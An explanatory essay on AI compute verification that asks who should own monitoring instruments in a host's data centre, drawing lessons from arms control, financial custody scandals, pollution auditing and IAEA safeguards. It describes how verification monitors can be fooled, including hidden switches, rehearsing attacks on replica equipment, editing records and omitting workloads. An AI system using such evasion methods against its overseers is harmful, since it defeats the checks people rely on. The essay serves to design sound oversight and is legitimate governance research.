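# Who should own the monitoring instruments when the inspected party hosts the AI system

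## What does it mean to own an instrument in someone else's data centre?

Verification means checking whether a party does what it has declared or promised to do. In artificial intelligence (AI), much of the evidence is inside data centres, buildings full of specialised chips, which usually belong to the party under inspection. That party is the host, and the party checking its claims is the inspector. The inspector needs instruments, meaning devices or programs whose output serves as evidence about the host. Examples include cameras, seals, logs, test suites and network taps (devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable). Whoever controls an instrument can influence its output, so the choice of owner matters as much as the choice of sensor.

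### One data centre, four claims

Suppose a company trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and serves it to customers from its own data centre. Its government may have an interest in the building or may run it. The host then controls the model, the network, the staff and physical access to the building. Some hosts also control the chips. Google designs its own AI processors, and *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) counts four new systems in a single year.

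A customer, a regulator or a rival state might first want to know which model is answering. The host says it is the one that passed the agreed safety tests, but could be running a cheaper or newer model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) considers this problem for a client whose untrusted server may pass off some other output as the declared model's. The host may also claim that it has declared everything it trains. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, describes a narrow version of that claim, in which the chips do only inference (running a finished model) and no training.

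Safeguards are harder to define. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests specifying them through data, as filters on what users send and oversight checks on what the model returns. Finally, the host may claim that nobody uses the model for banned purposes. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives covert influence campaigns and fraud as examples. Cankaya considers the banned use of an approved model the hardest violation to defend against, because nothing about the model itself breaks the rules.

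Demand for such checks grew in 2026. In July, AI company researchers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing frontier development (Fortune, 2026). In November, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Inspectors cannot check such an agreement until someone specifies which systems and records it covers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims and then how to check them.

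Inspectors want to measure inside the data centre because the host's own reports and tests from outside both leave gaps. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that recent rules in the EU, the US and China include self-reporting by developers, but says that self-reporting does not replace external verification. Baker and colleagues point out that questions put through a public website never reach a deployment that the host keeps private. A dishonest host might recognise the tester from the wording of the questions or the network address, and answer with special care. A model's answers also reveal little about its training history.

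### False readings and leaked secrets

The inspector worries about getting a false reading because somebody has altered the instrument, fed it recorded data, or attached it to a cable that carries nothing of interest. The host worries about leaks, since a device with enough access to identify a model may also have access to customers' conversations, the company's code, and the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and are enough to copy the model. In Cankaya's worst case, the inspector is a hostile government working with its own domestic companies, and it intends to steal this information.

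The two fears conflict, and arms control has long faced the same difficulty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections gave assurance, but they also gave opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. In a data centre, Daley argues, a monitor used to check whether a training run stayed below a limit could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Even a series of harmless-looking summaries might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

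Specialists in treaty equipment use "authentication" for the process that gives the inspector confidence that an instrument gives accurate readings, and "certification" for the one that assures the host that it is safe to admit and leaks no secrets. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Brotz reduces both processes to establishing that the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

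The second finding is much harder to establish. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, warn of the "hidden switch", a covert feature that someone builds into a system to gain an advantage. A radiation detector might measure every test sample correctly and still pass a forbidden item when a secret trigger is present. Ordinary testing will not expose the switch because the testers do not know the trigger. The same would be true of a program that screens AI workloads.

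The meaning of "authentication" varies between fields. Kouzes and Fuller note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, has typically applied the term to the validity of data and used "vulnerability assessment" for the equipment. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, uses "authentication" for both. The broader sense is the useful one here because a sound device is of little help if somebody can alter its output on the way to the inspector.

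### Ownership as a bundle of powers

Legal title establishes who paid for a device and who may eventually remove it, but it does little to determine who can falsify its readings or use it to steal. Those abilities depend on several separate powers, which different parties may hold at different times.

The designer acts first, deciding what the instrument can sense and how easily others can understand it. Kouzes and Fuller would sometimes choose an older processor over a faster one because it has fewer unneeded features for an examiner to rule out. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, add that neither side should accept "black boxes" from the other, and that either can veto a design. Control over manufacture matters separately, because a factory can depart from the agreed design. Cankaya cites researchers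 who built a malicious chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, which left almost nothing for an electron microscope to find. Cankaya would therefore have each side distrust any processor not made in its own country, even after inspection.

MacArthur and colleagues observe that both sides will insist on being the last to examine the equipment alone. Only one can be, though random selection among identical copies is one way round this. Brotz counts equipment as provided by whichever party last had sole control of it. If the host buys an ordinary commercial instrument and has it ready before the inspectors arrive, the instrument is host-provided, whoever made it. By the same reasoning, if an inspector buys a network tap, ships it abroad and leaves it overnight in the host's storeroom, the tap becomes host-provided.

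Under this rule, the party that was not last alone with the device has the heavier burden of proof. The inspector must work harder at authentication if the host had it last, and the host must work harder at certification if the inspector did. The rule matters especially in a data centre, where instruments may have to run for months. An inspector's device left there unattended comes under the host's sole control every time the inspectors go home, unless guards or seals prevent it. But last sole control does not remove an earlier fault, such as a hidden switch installed at the factory, even if every later custodian was honest.

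Installation determines what the instrument measures. A genuine tap on the wrong cable accurately records irrelevant traffic, so Kouzes and Fuller expect the inspector to watch the equipment and its software being installed.

The next powers concern data and require a little cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file; changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. Brotz describes using hashes to compare the software on a device with a trusted "golden copy". A host can also commit to a record by handing over its hash, which discloses nothing useful about the record but exposes any later alteration. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what hardware and software it is running.

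Each of these tools depends on something that somebody controls. Whoever holds the signing key can put a valid signature on a false reading. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's handling of the chip's keys, which is a problem when the host designs its own chips. A hash check needs a trustworthy reference, and *Sable* (2026), which describes a proof of which model produced an output, forbids the server from supplying the reference values used to check that proof. Anyone can recompute those values if the model's weights are public, but there is no such easy remedy if a company keeps its weights secret. Keys are also a concern for the host. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory on the design of arms-control equipment list "no secret keys" among the host's conditions for a device from the inspector, presumably because the host cannot read encrypted messages that leave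 the building.

Seeing the data first gives either party an opportunity to abuse it. The host can delete awkward readings before the inspector sees them, and an inspector that gets the raw readings first can keep information it was never meant to have. Selective editing becomes much riskier for the host if it commits to its records before it learns which of them the inspector will ask for. However, the commitment proves only that the records have not changed since it was made, and they may have been false from the start.

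Repair and removal deserve more attention than they get. Kouzes and Fuller say that an instrument may need fresh authentication after maintenance or an upgrade, and that spare parts need protection while in storage. A technician fitting a replacement circuit board has much the same opportunity to tamper with the instrument as its original manufacturer. Removal poses a risk to the host, because the device may carry secrets out of the building in its memory. MacArthur and colleagues want equipment that retains nothing sensitive once powered down. If the host never lets the device leave, however, the inspector cannot take it apart in its own laboratory and may have to make do with a duplicate.

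The last power is the right to decide what an anomaly means. Cankaya notes that a hash mismatch alone does not show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. If the host can always call the mismatch a malfunction, even a working instrument deters very little. But an inspector who treats every fault as a breach will raise so many false alarms that the agreement soon collapses. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice, but leaves open what the investigation should involve, because that is partly a political question.

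### Three arrangements

An arrangement is therefore best described by who holds the decisive powers, above all who last had sole control of the instrument, who holds the keys and who sees the data first. Under host control, the inspected party holds these powers, and the inspector examines only what the host allows. Kouzes and Fuller thought this the most likely arrangement when the measured object is itself secret. Under inspector control, the inspector brings the instrument and the host certifies it. Under neutral control, the powers lie with a neutral body, an organisation that holds or runs instruments for all parties and is neither the host nor its rival. Real arrangements often mix the three.

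The IAEA is both a neutral body and an inspector, so its practices may not carry over to a treaty between two rival states. MacArthur and colleagues class most of its safeguards inspections as "inspector-driven", meaning that the agency designs and builds the equipment and the host then has an opportunity to certify it. But Brotz describes the agency as a central authority that confirms the declarations of many member states. In a bilateral treaty, each state is host at home and inspector abroad, and the inspector is a rival with its own uses for what it learns. A plant operator's acceptance of an IAEA camera therefore does not show that an American laboratory would accept a Chinese one. Daley's imagined US-China agreement puts a jointly governed technical secretariat between the two states to receive records.

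### Cheating that has to stay hidden

No arrangement will make cheating impossible, but it may be enough to make detection likely. Cryptographers used to design mainly for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may break the rules in any way, and guarding against it takes a lot of computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed a type in between, the covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to escape detection. They had in mind settings such as business and diplomacy, where being caught has serious consequences.

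Their guarantee comes with a number, the deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. Any attempt to cheat must meet with detection with probability at least ε. In their basic protocol one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check that it is sound, which gives ε = 1/2. Ten copies raise it to 9/10. Cankaya carries the idea over to treaties as a condition on incentives:

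p × C > G

Here p is the chance of detection, C the cheater's loss if caught, and G the expected gain. If a host would lose five times what it hopes to gain, any chance of detection above one in five should deter it. Even a small random sample can make detection likely. Suppose the inspector examines one recorded workload in every hundred, chosen at random, and a forbidden project needs 300 workloads. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, provided that every workload is recorded and the inspector can recognise a violation.

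Both provisos depend on who controls the instruments, and the other terms can also vary. As Cankaya concedes, a host can secretly rehearse an attack on a replica of the equipment and attack the real equipment only once the method works reliably. If the host can plausibly blame a malfunction, C falls. G may be enormous. Daley allows that a large enough lead in AI could bring a lasting and decisive advantage, in which case even a high chance of exposure might not deter the host.

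The condition also protects the inspector better than the host. Aumann and Lindell state that a covert cheat may succeed in obtaining another party's private information, and they guarantee only a fair chance of detection. That may be enough for an inspector who samples repeatedly, but detecting that a host's weights have been copied does not undo the copying. This helps explain an asymmetry that MacArthur and colleagues noticed in arms control, where the host demands total confidence in certification while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence in authentication.

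### Five tests of credible assurance

An arrangement gives credible assurance if it passes five tests. The readings must be true, which is what authentication checks. Coverage must also be complete. Brotz treats correctness as a property of a piece of equipment and completeness as a property of the whole system. Faultless taps on every cable in one building reveal nothing about a second building that the host has not declared. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. They reason that a cheater will pick whichever route carries the lowest chance of detection, which means the weakest part of the system determines p for the whole.

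The host's secrets must stay safe. Under Daley's standard, the host should be able to verify for itself what the instruments collected, what the inspector kept and what the inspector passed on, rather than rely on a promise of discretion. Whether anyone can meet that standard against a hostile state remains, in Daley's word, "conjecture".

Interference by either side must be visible. One way to achieve this is a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that shows if somebody has opened it. The inspector depends on such devices more than the host does, because the host controls the building. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will be enough against a capable state in the near future, and assumes that cameras, sensors or even guards will supplement them.

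Finally, the result has to persuade outsiders, such as other governments, legislatures and the public, who will never see the instrument. Evidence that satisfies an inspector may not convince them. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among the ways to detect violations, but note that third parties find it harder to verify. Better measurement doesn't guarantee agreement either. Daley recounts that opponents in the test-ban debates seized on the possibility of muffling a nuclear explosion inside a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

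## What happens when the measured party keeps the records or picks the checker?

AI inspection is too young to have a record of which arrangements fail, but finance and pollution control have long ones. In both fields, the measured party has sometimes kept its own books or hired its own checker, and a bankruptcy, a second measurement or a satellite has later revealed the truth. People tend to call a check "independent" without saying in what respect. It matters who holds the asset, who pays the checker, who carries messages between them, and whether anybody measures again.

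### How separate custody works

An investor cannot watch what a fund manager does with their money, so the usual arrangement divides the work. The manager decides what to buy and sell. A custodian, typically a bank, holds the securities and cash and keeps its own record of both. An auditor compares the manager's books with the custodian's record. The custodian also sends statements directly to the investor.

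Suppose the manager reports that a client owns 10,000 shares in a steel company. If the manager never bought them, the custodian's record shows no shares. If the manager bought them and then sold them to pay a gambling debt, the custodian has a record of the sale and of where the money went. If the manager shows the auditor one set of books and the client another, the client can compare the manager's statement with the custodian's. The auditor also counts the shares again, in case the custodian is careless or dishonest. These checks do not protect the client from bad investments, and they do little to verify prices. When an asset rarely trades, the custodian can confirm that it exists but often has to rely on the manager for its value.

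Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker, ran an investment business without these divisions. His own firm chose the investments, supposedly carried out the trades, held the securities and printed the client statements. In fact, it bought almost nothing for these clients. It kept their money in a bank account and paid withdrawals from it. Staff looked up old share prices, chose trades that would have produced the right profit, and printed backdated confirmations. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed balances of about 65 billion dollars, almost all of it fictitious. Madoff's auditor was a small suburban practice with one active accountant.

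Frank DiPascali, Madoff's deputy, testified that during a visit by accountants, staff forged ledgers, cooled the warm printouts in a refrigerator and threw them around to make them look used. Throughout the fraud, the Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares centrally, had its own genuine record of what Madoff's firm had on deposit. In 2006 Madoff gave the firm's account number there to investigators from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. He later told the SEC's inspector general that he had expected to be exposed within days, but the investigators never compared the depository's records with the client statements. Madoff had sole control of every document until his visitors saw it. He could not alter the depository's record, but it could expose him only if somebody consulted it directly.

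### The rule after Madoff

In December 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule for investment advisers, and National Law Review says the Madoff scandal inspired the change. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Custody Rule* lists the main duties. An adviser must generally keep client assets with a qualified custodian, which must send statements directly to the clients. An independent accountant must verify the assets in a surprise examination every year. If the custodian is the adviser itself or a related company, the adviser also needs an outside accountant's report on the controls over those assets.

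The rule therefore didn't forbid Madoff's structure. An adviser can still hold its clients' assets, but has to pay for an extra check. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Custody Rule Amendments Adopted by the SEC* (2010) that the SEC wanted to encourage independent custody as the best practice. The check is a surprise visit, which gives the adviser less time to forge a ledger. However, another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that advisers to private funds are exempt from the surprise examination if the funds have annual audits.

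The 2009 version remains in force in December 2026. According to Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*, the SEC voted four to one in February 2023 to propose replacing it with a broader rule that would cover all kinds of assets. The law firm Bressler recounts that the industry objected strongly and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. On 1 October 2026 the SEC proposed new custody rules that would let advisers hold some crypto assets themselves. PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds* (2026) gives 7 December as the comment deadline.

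CryptoDesk's *The SEC Just Proposed a New Crypto Custody Rule* (2026) stresses that the permission would be narrow, applying mainly when no suitable outside custodian is available for an asset. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports the SEC's concern that custodians may need many months to catch up with a newly developed asset. AI hosts can make a stronger version of this argument, because nobody else may be able to hold a running data centre.

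### Who carries the message

Wirecard, a German payments company, appeared to have the separation that Madoff's firm lacked. According to its accounts, trustees held 1.9 billion euros for it at banks in Asia, and its auditor, EY, approved the accounts year after year. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, and had not checked with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the cash. By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both said Wirecard was not a customer and the documents were false. In June 2020 Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

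Auditors' standard tool for this problem is the confirmation request, in which the auditor writes to the bank and asks what the client has on deposit. The bank's answer is more reliable than the client's because the bank normally has no reason to lie, but only if the request reaches the real bank and the reply comes back unaltered. A client who chooses which accounts are checked can direct the auditor to genuine ones. A client who posts the letters can send them to an accomplice, and one who collects the replies can rewrite them.

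The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, rewrote its standard on confirmations in 2023. The new standard, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to audits for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It makes the auditor responsible for selecting the items to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the responses, according to a PCAOB summary.

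The old standard already required auditors to control the process, but many neglected to do so. The SEC cites continued inspection findings and enforcement actions among the reasons for the change. Jim Hamilton's blog on securities regulation (2023) reports that some auditors had not considered checking where an electronic reply came from, so they had no good reason to think that the bank named on the reply had written it.

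Under the new standard, negative confirmations, which ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, are also never enough by themselves. They treat silence as agreement, so anyone who can block the letter can produce a clean result. In some cases, instead of sending a letter, an auditor may directly access information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains, according to the official notice on Justia (2023). The client has fewer chances to interfere when the auditor logs in to the bank's own system.

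Some banks answer auditors only through a particular service provider. The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, quotes the PCAOB's warning that auditors must decide whether they can rely on that provider's processes and controls. An inspector who receives a data centre's logs through the host's own network or web portal must likewise decide whether to rely on that system.

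### What a proof of reserves leaves out

Crypto exchanges have tried to replace the auditor's letter with cryptography. The failure of the exchange FTX gave customers good reason to ask for something better. FTX held its customers' assets and also kept the ledger of what it owed them. Its software let a sister trading firm, Alameda Research, run a negative balance, which ordinary customers could not do. Alameda spent the customers' money, and when they tried to withdraw it in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A US jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later.

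A proof of reserves, in its fuller form, has two halves. For the assets, the exchange points to addresses on a public blockchain and signs a fresh message with the secret keys that control them, which shows that it can move those coins. For the debts, it makes a list of customer balances and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each entry. It then combines the entries in pairs, adding the balances and hashing the result, and repeats this until one hash and one total remain. The exchange publishes both. Each customer receives the few neighbouring hashes and sums needed to recompute the path from their own entry to the top, and can check that the total includes their balance. If R is the value of the coins and L the published total of the debts, the exchange claims that:

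R ≥ L

The signature does not prove that the exchange alone owns and controls the coins. The exchange may have borrowed them that morning, pledged them to a lender, or shared the key with somebody else. L covers only the debts on the list, so an unlisted bank loan can make an exchange insolvent even though R exceeds L. Some exchanges publish R without L, which does not show whether they have enough coins to cover their debts.

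Leaving customers off the list is riskier, because any of them might check. If an exchange omits n accounts and each of those customers checks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 100 omitted accounts and a one-in-fifty chance that each customer checks, that is about 87 per cent. But a dishonest exchange would omit accounts whose owners are unlikely to expose it, such as those nobody has opened for years or a few very large ones whose owners are in on the fraud.

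Negative entries are another way to cheat. An exchange in FTX's position could list its sister firm's balance as minus 8 billion dollars, which would lower L by 8 billion dollars while every ordinary customer's check still succeeded. Better designs use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that no entry is negative without revealing the entries. These proofs can't detect a debt that the exchange never recorded. The PCAOB warned investors in March 2023 that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits.

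An AI host could offer similar evidence. It could commit to a list of its workloads and let an inspector check any entry, but every check could succeed even if the list omitted a forbidden training run. Customers in finance have a reason to look for their own entries, whereas a secret training run has no customer outside the project who would notice it was missing.

### Who pays the checker

Wirecard paid its auditor, EY, and Madoff chose his own accountant. These two scandals cannot show whether such arrangements caused the audits to fail, since most auditors work for the companies they audit and most of those companies are not frauds. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence.

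Since 1996 Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. The plant hires and pays the auditor. Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the information was unreliable, even though an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

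In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to randomly select about half of 473 plants and change how their auditors were chosen and paid. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced, typically about ten days later, to repeat a random fifth of the readings. Those colleges could not audit plants of this class, so they were not competing for the work. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

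The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still audited on the ordinary terms, to check the old system's results. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had put 73 per cent of plants at between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Reporting levels just under the limit makes sense for an auditor who wants to show a pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance.

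The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new terms applied, so the lottery had not simply brought in more honest people. The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water and mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

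Auditors in the trial still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day, and roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other industries or countries. But the incentive the trial removed, a checker's fear of losing the client, is present wherever the measured party chooses the checker, as AI companies often do when they bring in outsiders to evaluate their models.

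### Moving the record out of local hands

China left its air monitors where they were but took the readings away from the local environmental bureaus that had been reporting them. The bureaus used to collect the data and pass them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting targets, which had come to include air quality. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number.

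Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected the stations to a network that sends it readings in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) found the exact day each of 123 cities, with 654 stations in total, was connected. They used regression discontinuity to compare readings just before and just after that day. The air should not suddenly get worse on the day a city connects its monitors, so a jump in reported pollution points to earlier under-reporting.

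The main measure was PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across, because the equipment and method for measuring it stayed the same. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after the change. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. Some cities chose to change before the official deadline and might have waited for a clean season to disguise the difference. But in the 84 cities that changed at the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms per cubic metre.

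Other results fit the officials' motives. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had less to gain from falsifying the other pollutants. Nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Of the 74 cities with complete enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a statistically significant rise, and the rises tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities. Some local bureaus had apparently been reporting honestly, but a reader of the old figures could not have known which ones.

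Besides changing who reported the readings, the new system allowed remote control of the measurements and raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations conflicted, so part of the estimated improvement may come from those checks. It also required more hours of data per day, but Greenstone and colleagues calculate that this could not have produced the jump.

The change also left the monitors within reach of local officials. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an used a copied key to enter an automated station and stuffed cotton gauze into the air inlet. A court jailed them the following year. The sensor worked and the network transmitted its readings accurately, but the gauze had filtered the air before it was measured.

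### Which separation does the work?

The scandals are the weakest evidence, because frauds become famous only after they collapse and nobody counts the ones that a custodian prevented. They do show how particular safeguards can fail. In Madoff's case, an outside record was useless because nobody consulted it. Wirecard shows that a supposed outside holder gives no protection if the client supplies the proof of what is held. The China study has many more cases and isolates the effect of how the record was handled fairly well. The Gujarat study has the strongest design because plants were assigned to the new terms at random, but it tested those terms as a package, so it can't separate their effects.

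Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the reform would have worked separately. Without repeat measurements, a better-paid auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. Repeat measurements would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business. If the regulator assigns auditors but pays them too little, they will still skip the measurements.

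There is some evidence on individual parts of the treatment, although it does not come from random assignment. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants on the old terms after a college had recently repeated one of their readings. As with sampling workloads, a modest rate of repetition can make at least one check likely. An auditor who lies about ten plants, each with a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, has about an 89 per cent chance of at least one such visit.

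On this evidence, who pays the auditors matters a good deal, and repeat measurement may matter more. Without repeat measurements, neither the Gujarat researchers nor whoever was paying the auditors could have told honest auditors from dishonest ones. An inspector who has to choose between funding the instruments and having the right to repeat their measurements should probably choose the right to repeat them.

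### What can go into custody when the asset is a data centre?

An outside body that took custody of a data centre would become its host, because a data centre is useful only while somebody runs it, and whoever runs it controls the staff, power, network and chips. The new host would have access to the model's weights and the customers' conversations, so it would need an inspector of its own. A bank can take custody of shares without this problem, because a share is an entry in a register that the bank can hold for years without using, and the owner loses nothing.

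Cloud computing is a partial exception. Many AI companies rent their chips from a cloud provider, which keeps its own records of how many chips each tenant used and for how long. The tenant cannot easily alter those records, so a domestic regulator could use them much as an auditor uses bank records to check a company's accounts. But the provider earns its money from the tenant, as the auditors in Gujarat did from the plants they audited, and it may also own a stake in the tenant. A rival state would trust an American provider's records little more than an American AI company's own.

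An AI host can hand over evidence about its data centre much more easily than the data centre itself. Madoff's staff could invent profitable trades because they recorded each trade after they knew the prices. If they had been required to deposit each day's trades with a custodian that evening, they would have had to predict later prices to fake a profit. A hash of the trades would have been enough, and an AI host could deposit a hash of its workload records every hour.

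A custodian could take a model's fingerprint into safekeeping on the day of its safety tests, for comparison with whatever the host is running six months later. The inspector would have to confirm that the fingerprint came from the tested model, because a host that computes it alone could deposit the fingerprint of something else. Control of signing keys can also be divided. Crypto custodians often require signatures from any two of three keys to approve a transfer. An instrument could require signatures from both the host and the inspector before a reading counts as final, so that neither could forge one alone.

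This kind of custody requires less of the custodian than a bank's does. An organisation that holds only hashes cannot leak the host's secrets, although it could still lose the hashes or collude over dates, and a body serving rival states would face political pressure that a bank does not. Several custodians could hold copies of the same hash, which would make it much harder to replace the hash unnoticed. Ordinary securities do not allow this, since two banks cannot both hold the same share.

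Extra copies cannot correct a record that was false when the host deposited it, so somebody still has to measure again. For an AI system, that means re-execution, or running a declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result. This is in one respect a better check than the engineering colleges' repeat visit, because a computation can be made to repeat almost exactly, while smoke from a chimney varies from week to week. But the colleges needed only a sample from the chimney, whereas repeating a training run requires the model and the data, which are the secrets the host most wants to keep in the building.

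## How do nuclear inspectors use instruments in plants they do not control?

The IAEA has dealt with this custody problem for decades. It leaves each nuclear plant with its owner and installs its own cameras, radiation detectors and seals inside. In a guide for governments, the IAEA (2014) counts hundreds of systems that run unattended in plants around the world. Most of the time, the only people near these systems are employees of the inspected party.

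### Independent measurement without duplication

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. It requires each state to run a national system that accounts for its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that system's findings.

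Paragraph 7 requires the checks to include the agency's own measurements, while paragraph 31 requires the agency to make "full use" of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication. These duties conflict whenever an operator already has a good instrument in the right place. A second instrument beside it would be independent, but it would cost more, take up space and expose more technicians to radiation.

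Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors may examine records, obtain duplicate samples, check the calibration of the operator's instruments and use their own equipment. But the agency may install instruments or apply seals only if the state agrees and they set out the terms in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a separate document of technical detail. The state can also object to particular inspectors and escort those it accepts. Routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points", and inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff.

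The host also controls the instrument's surroundings and supplies its electricity and often its internet connection. The IAEA guide describes a tool box that blocked a camera's view and was large enough to hold the nuclear material the camera was monitoring. The operator switched to smaller boxes. Plastic sheeting around building work can hide a fuel pool from a camera, and a lead blanket can shield a detector from radiation. Some operators label the agency's cables in two languages so that nobody unplugs a camera by accident. Most such interruptions are innocent, but an inspector who finds a gap in a recording has to establish whether it was innocent and may have to measure the whole inventory again.

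### What the partner gives up under joint use

The IAEA meets both duties through joint use, in which the agency relies on the same instrument as the operator or a state or regional authority such as Euratom. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), by Tolk, then at Sandia, and Zendel, then at the IAEA, sets out the conditions. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) gives more detail and cites an IAEA policy on joint use that took effect in 2006.

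If the operator of a plutonium plant wants to share a detector that measures the contents of sealed cans, the agency should join the project while engineers are still designing the detector, because protection is expensive to add later and sometimes impossible. The Deputy Director General who heads the safeguards department must approve the arrangement. Specialists must also look for weaknesses in how the partners will use the detector in that plant, even if the model has passed a general review. A sound detector may become open to tampering if its cable runs through a room where the operator's staff work alone.

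Inspectors then authenticate the detector and close it with IAEA seals or common seals. After that, the partner may not open it unless someone from the agency is present. Under Brotz's rule of last sole control, the detector now counts as inspector-provided, even if the operator paid for it. If it breaks down at night, the operator may have to wait for an inspector before anyone can repair it. The agency must also approve and install every software update. Tolk and colleagues add that a large change may require another vulnerability review.

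The operator may also have to wait for readings, and may never receive some of them. Tolk and colleagues suggest that joint use may be the wrong arrangement if the delay would disrupt production. Despite its name, joint use leaves most of the decisive powers with the inspector.

### Why the operator must declare first

The IAEA's formal finding for each accounting area in a plant is a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF), with its margin of error:

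MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken any material, material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so the agency has to tolerate some difference between what the operator declares and what the instruments show. Tolk and Zendel warn that an operator who sees the agency's data before making its declaration could exploit these errors.

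If a shared detector reads 1 per cent low, it shows 990 grams for a can that holds exactly 1,000 grams of plutonium. An operator with a more accurate measurement of its own knows the true figure but can declare 990. The inspector sees that the declaration matches the detector, and 10 grams go unrecorded. After 800 cans the operator has 8 kilograms of unrecorded plutonium, which is the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The operator would still have to make the rest of its accounts balance, but the detector would not reveal the missing plutonium.

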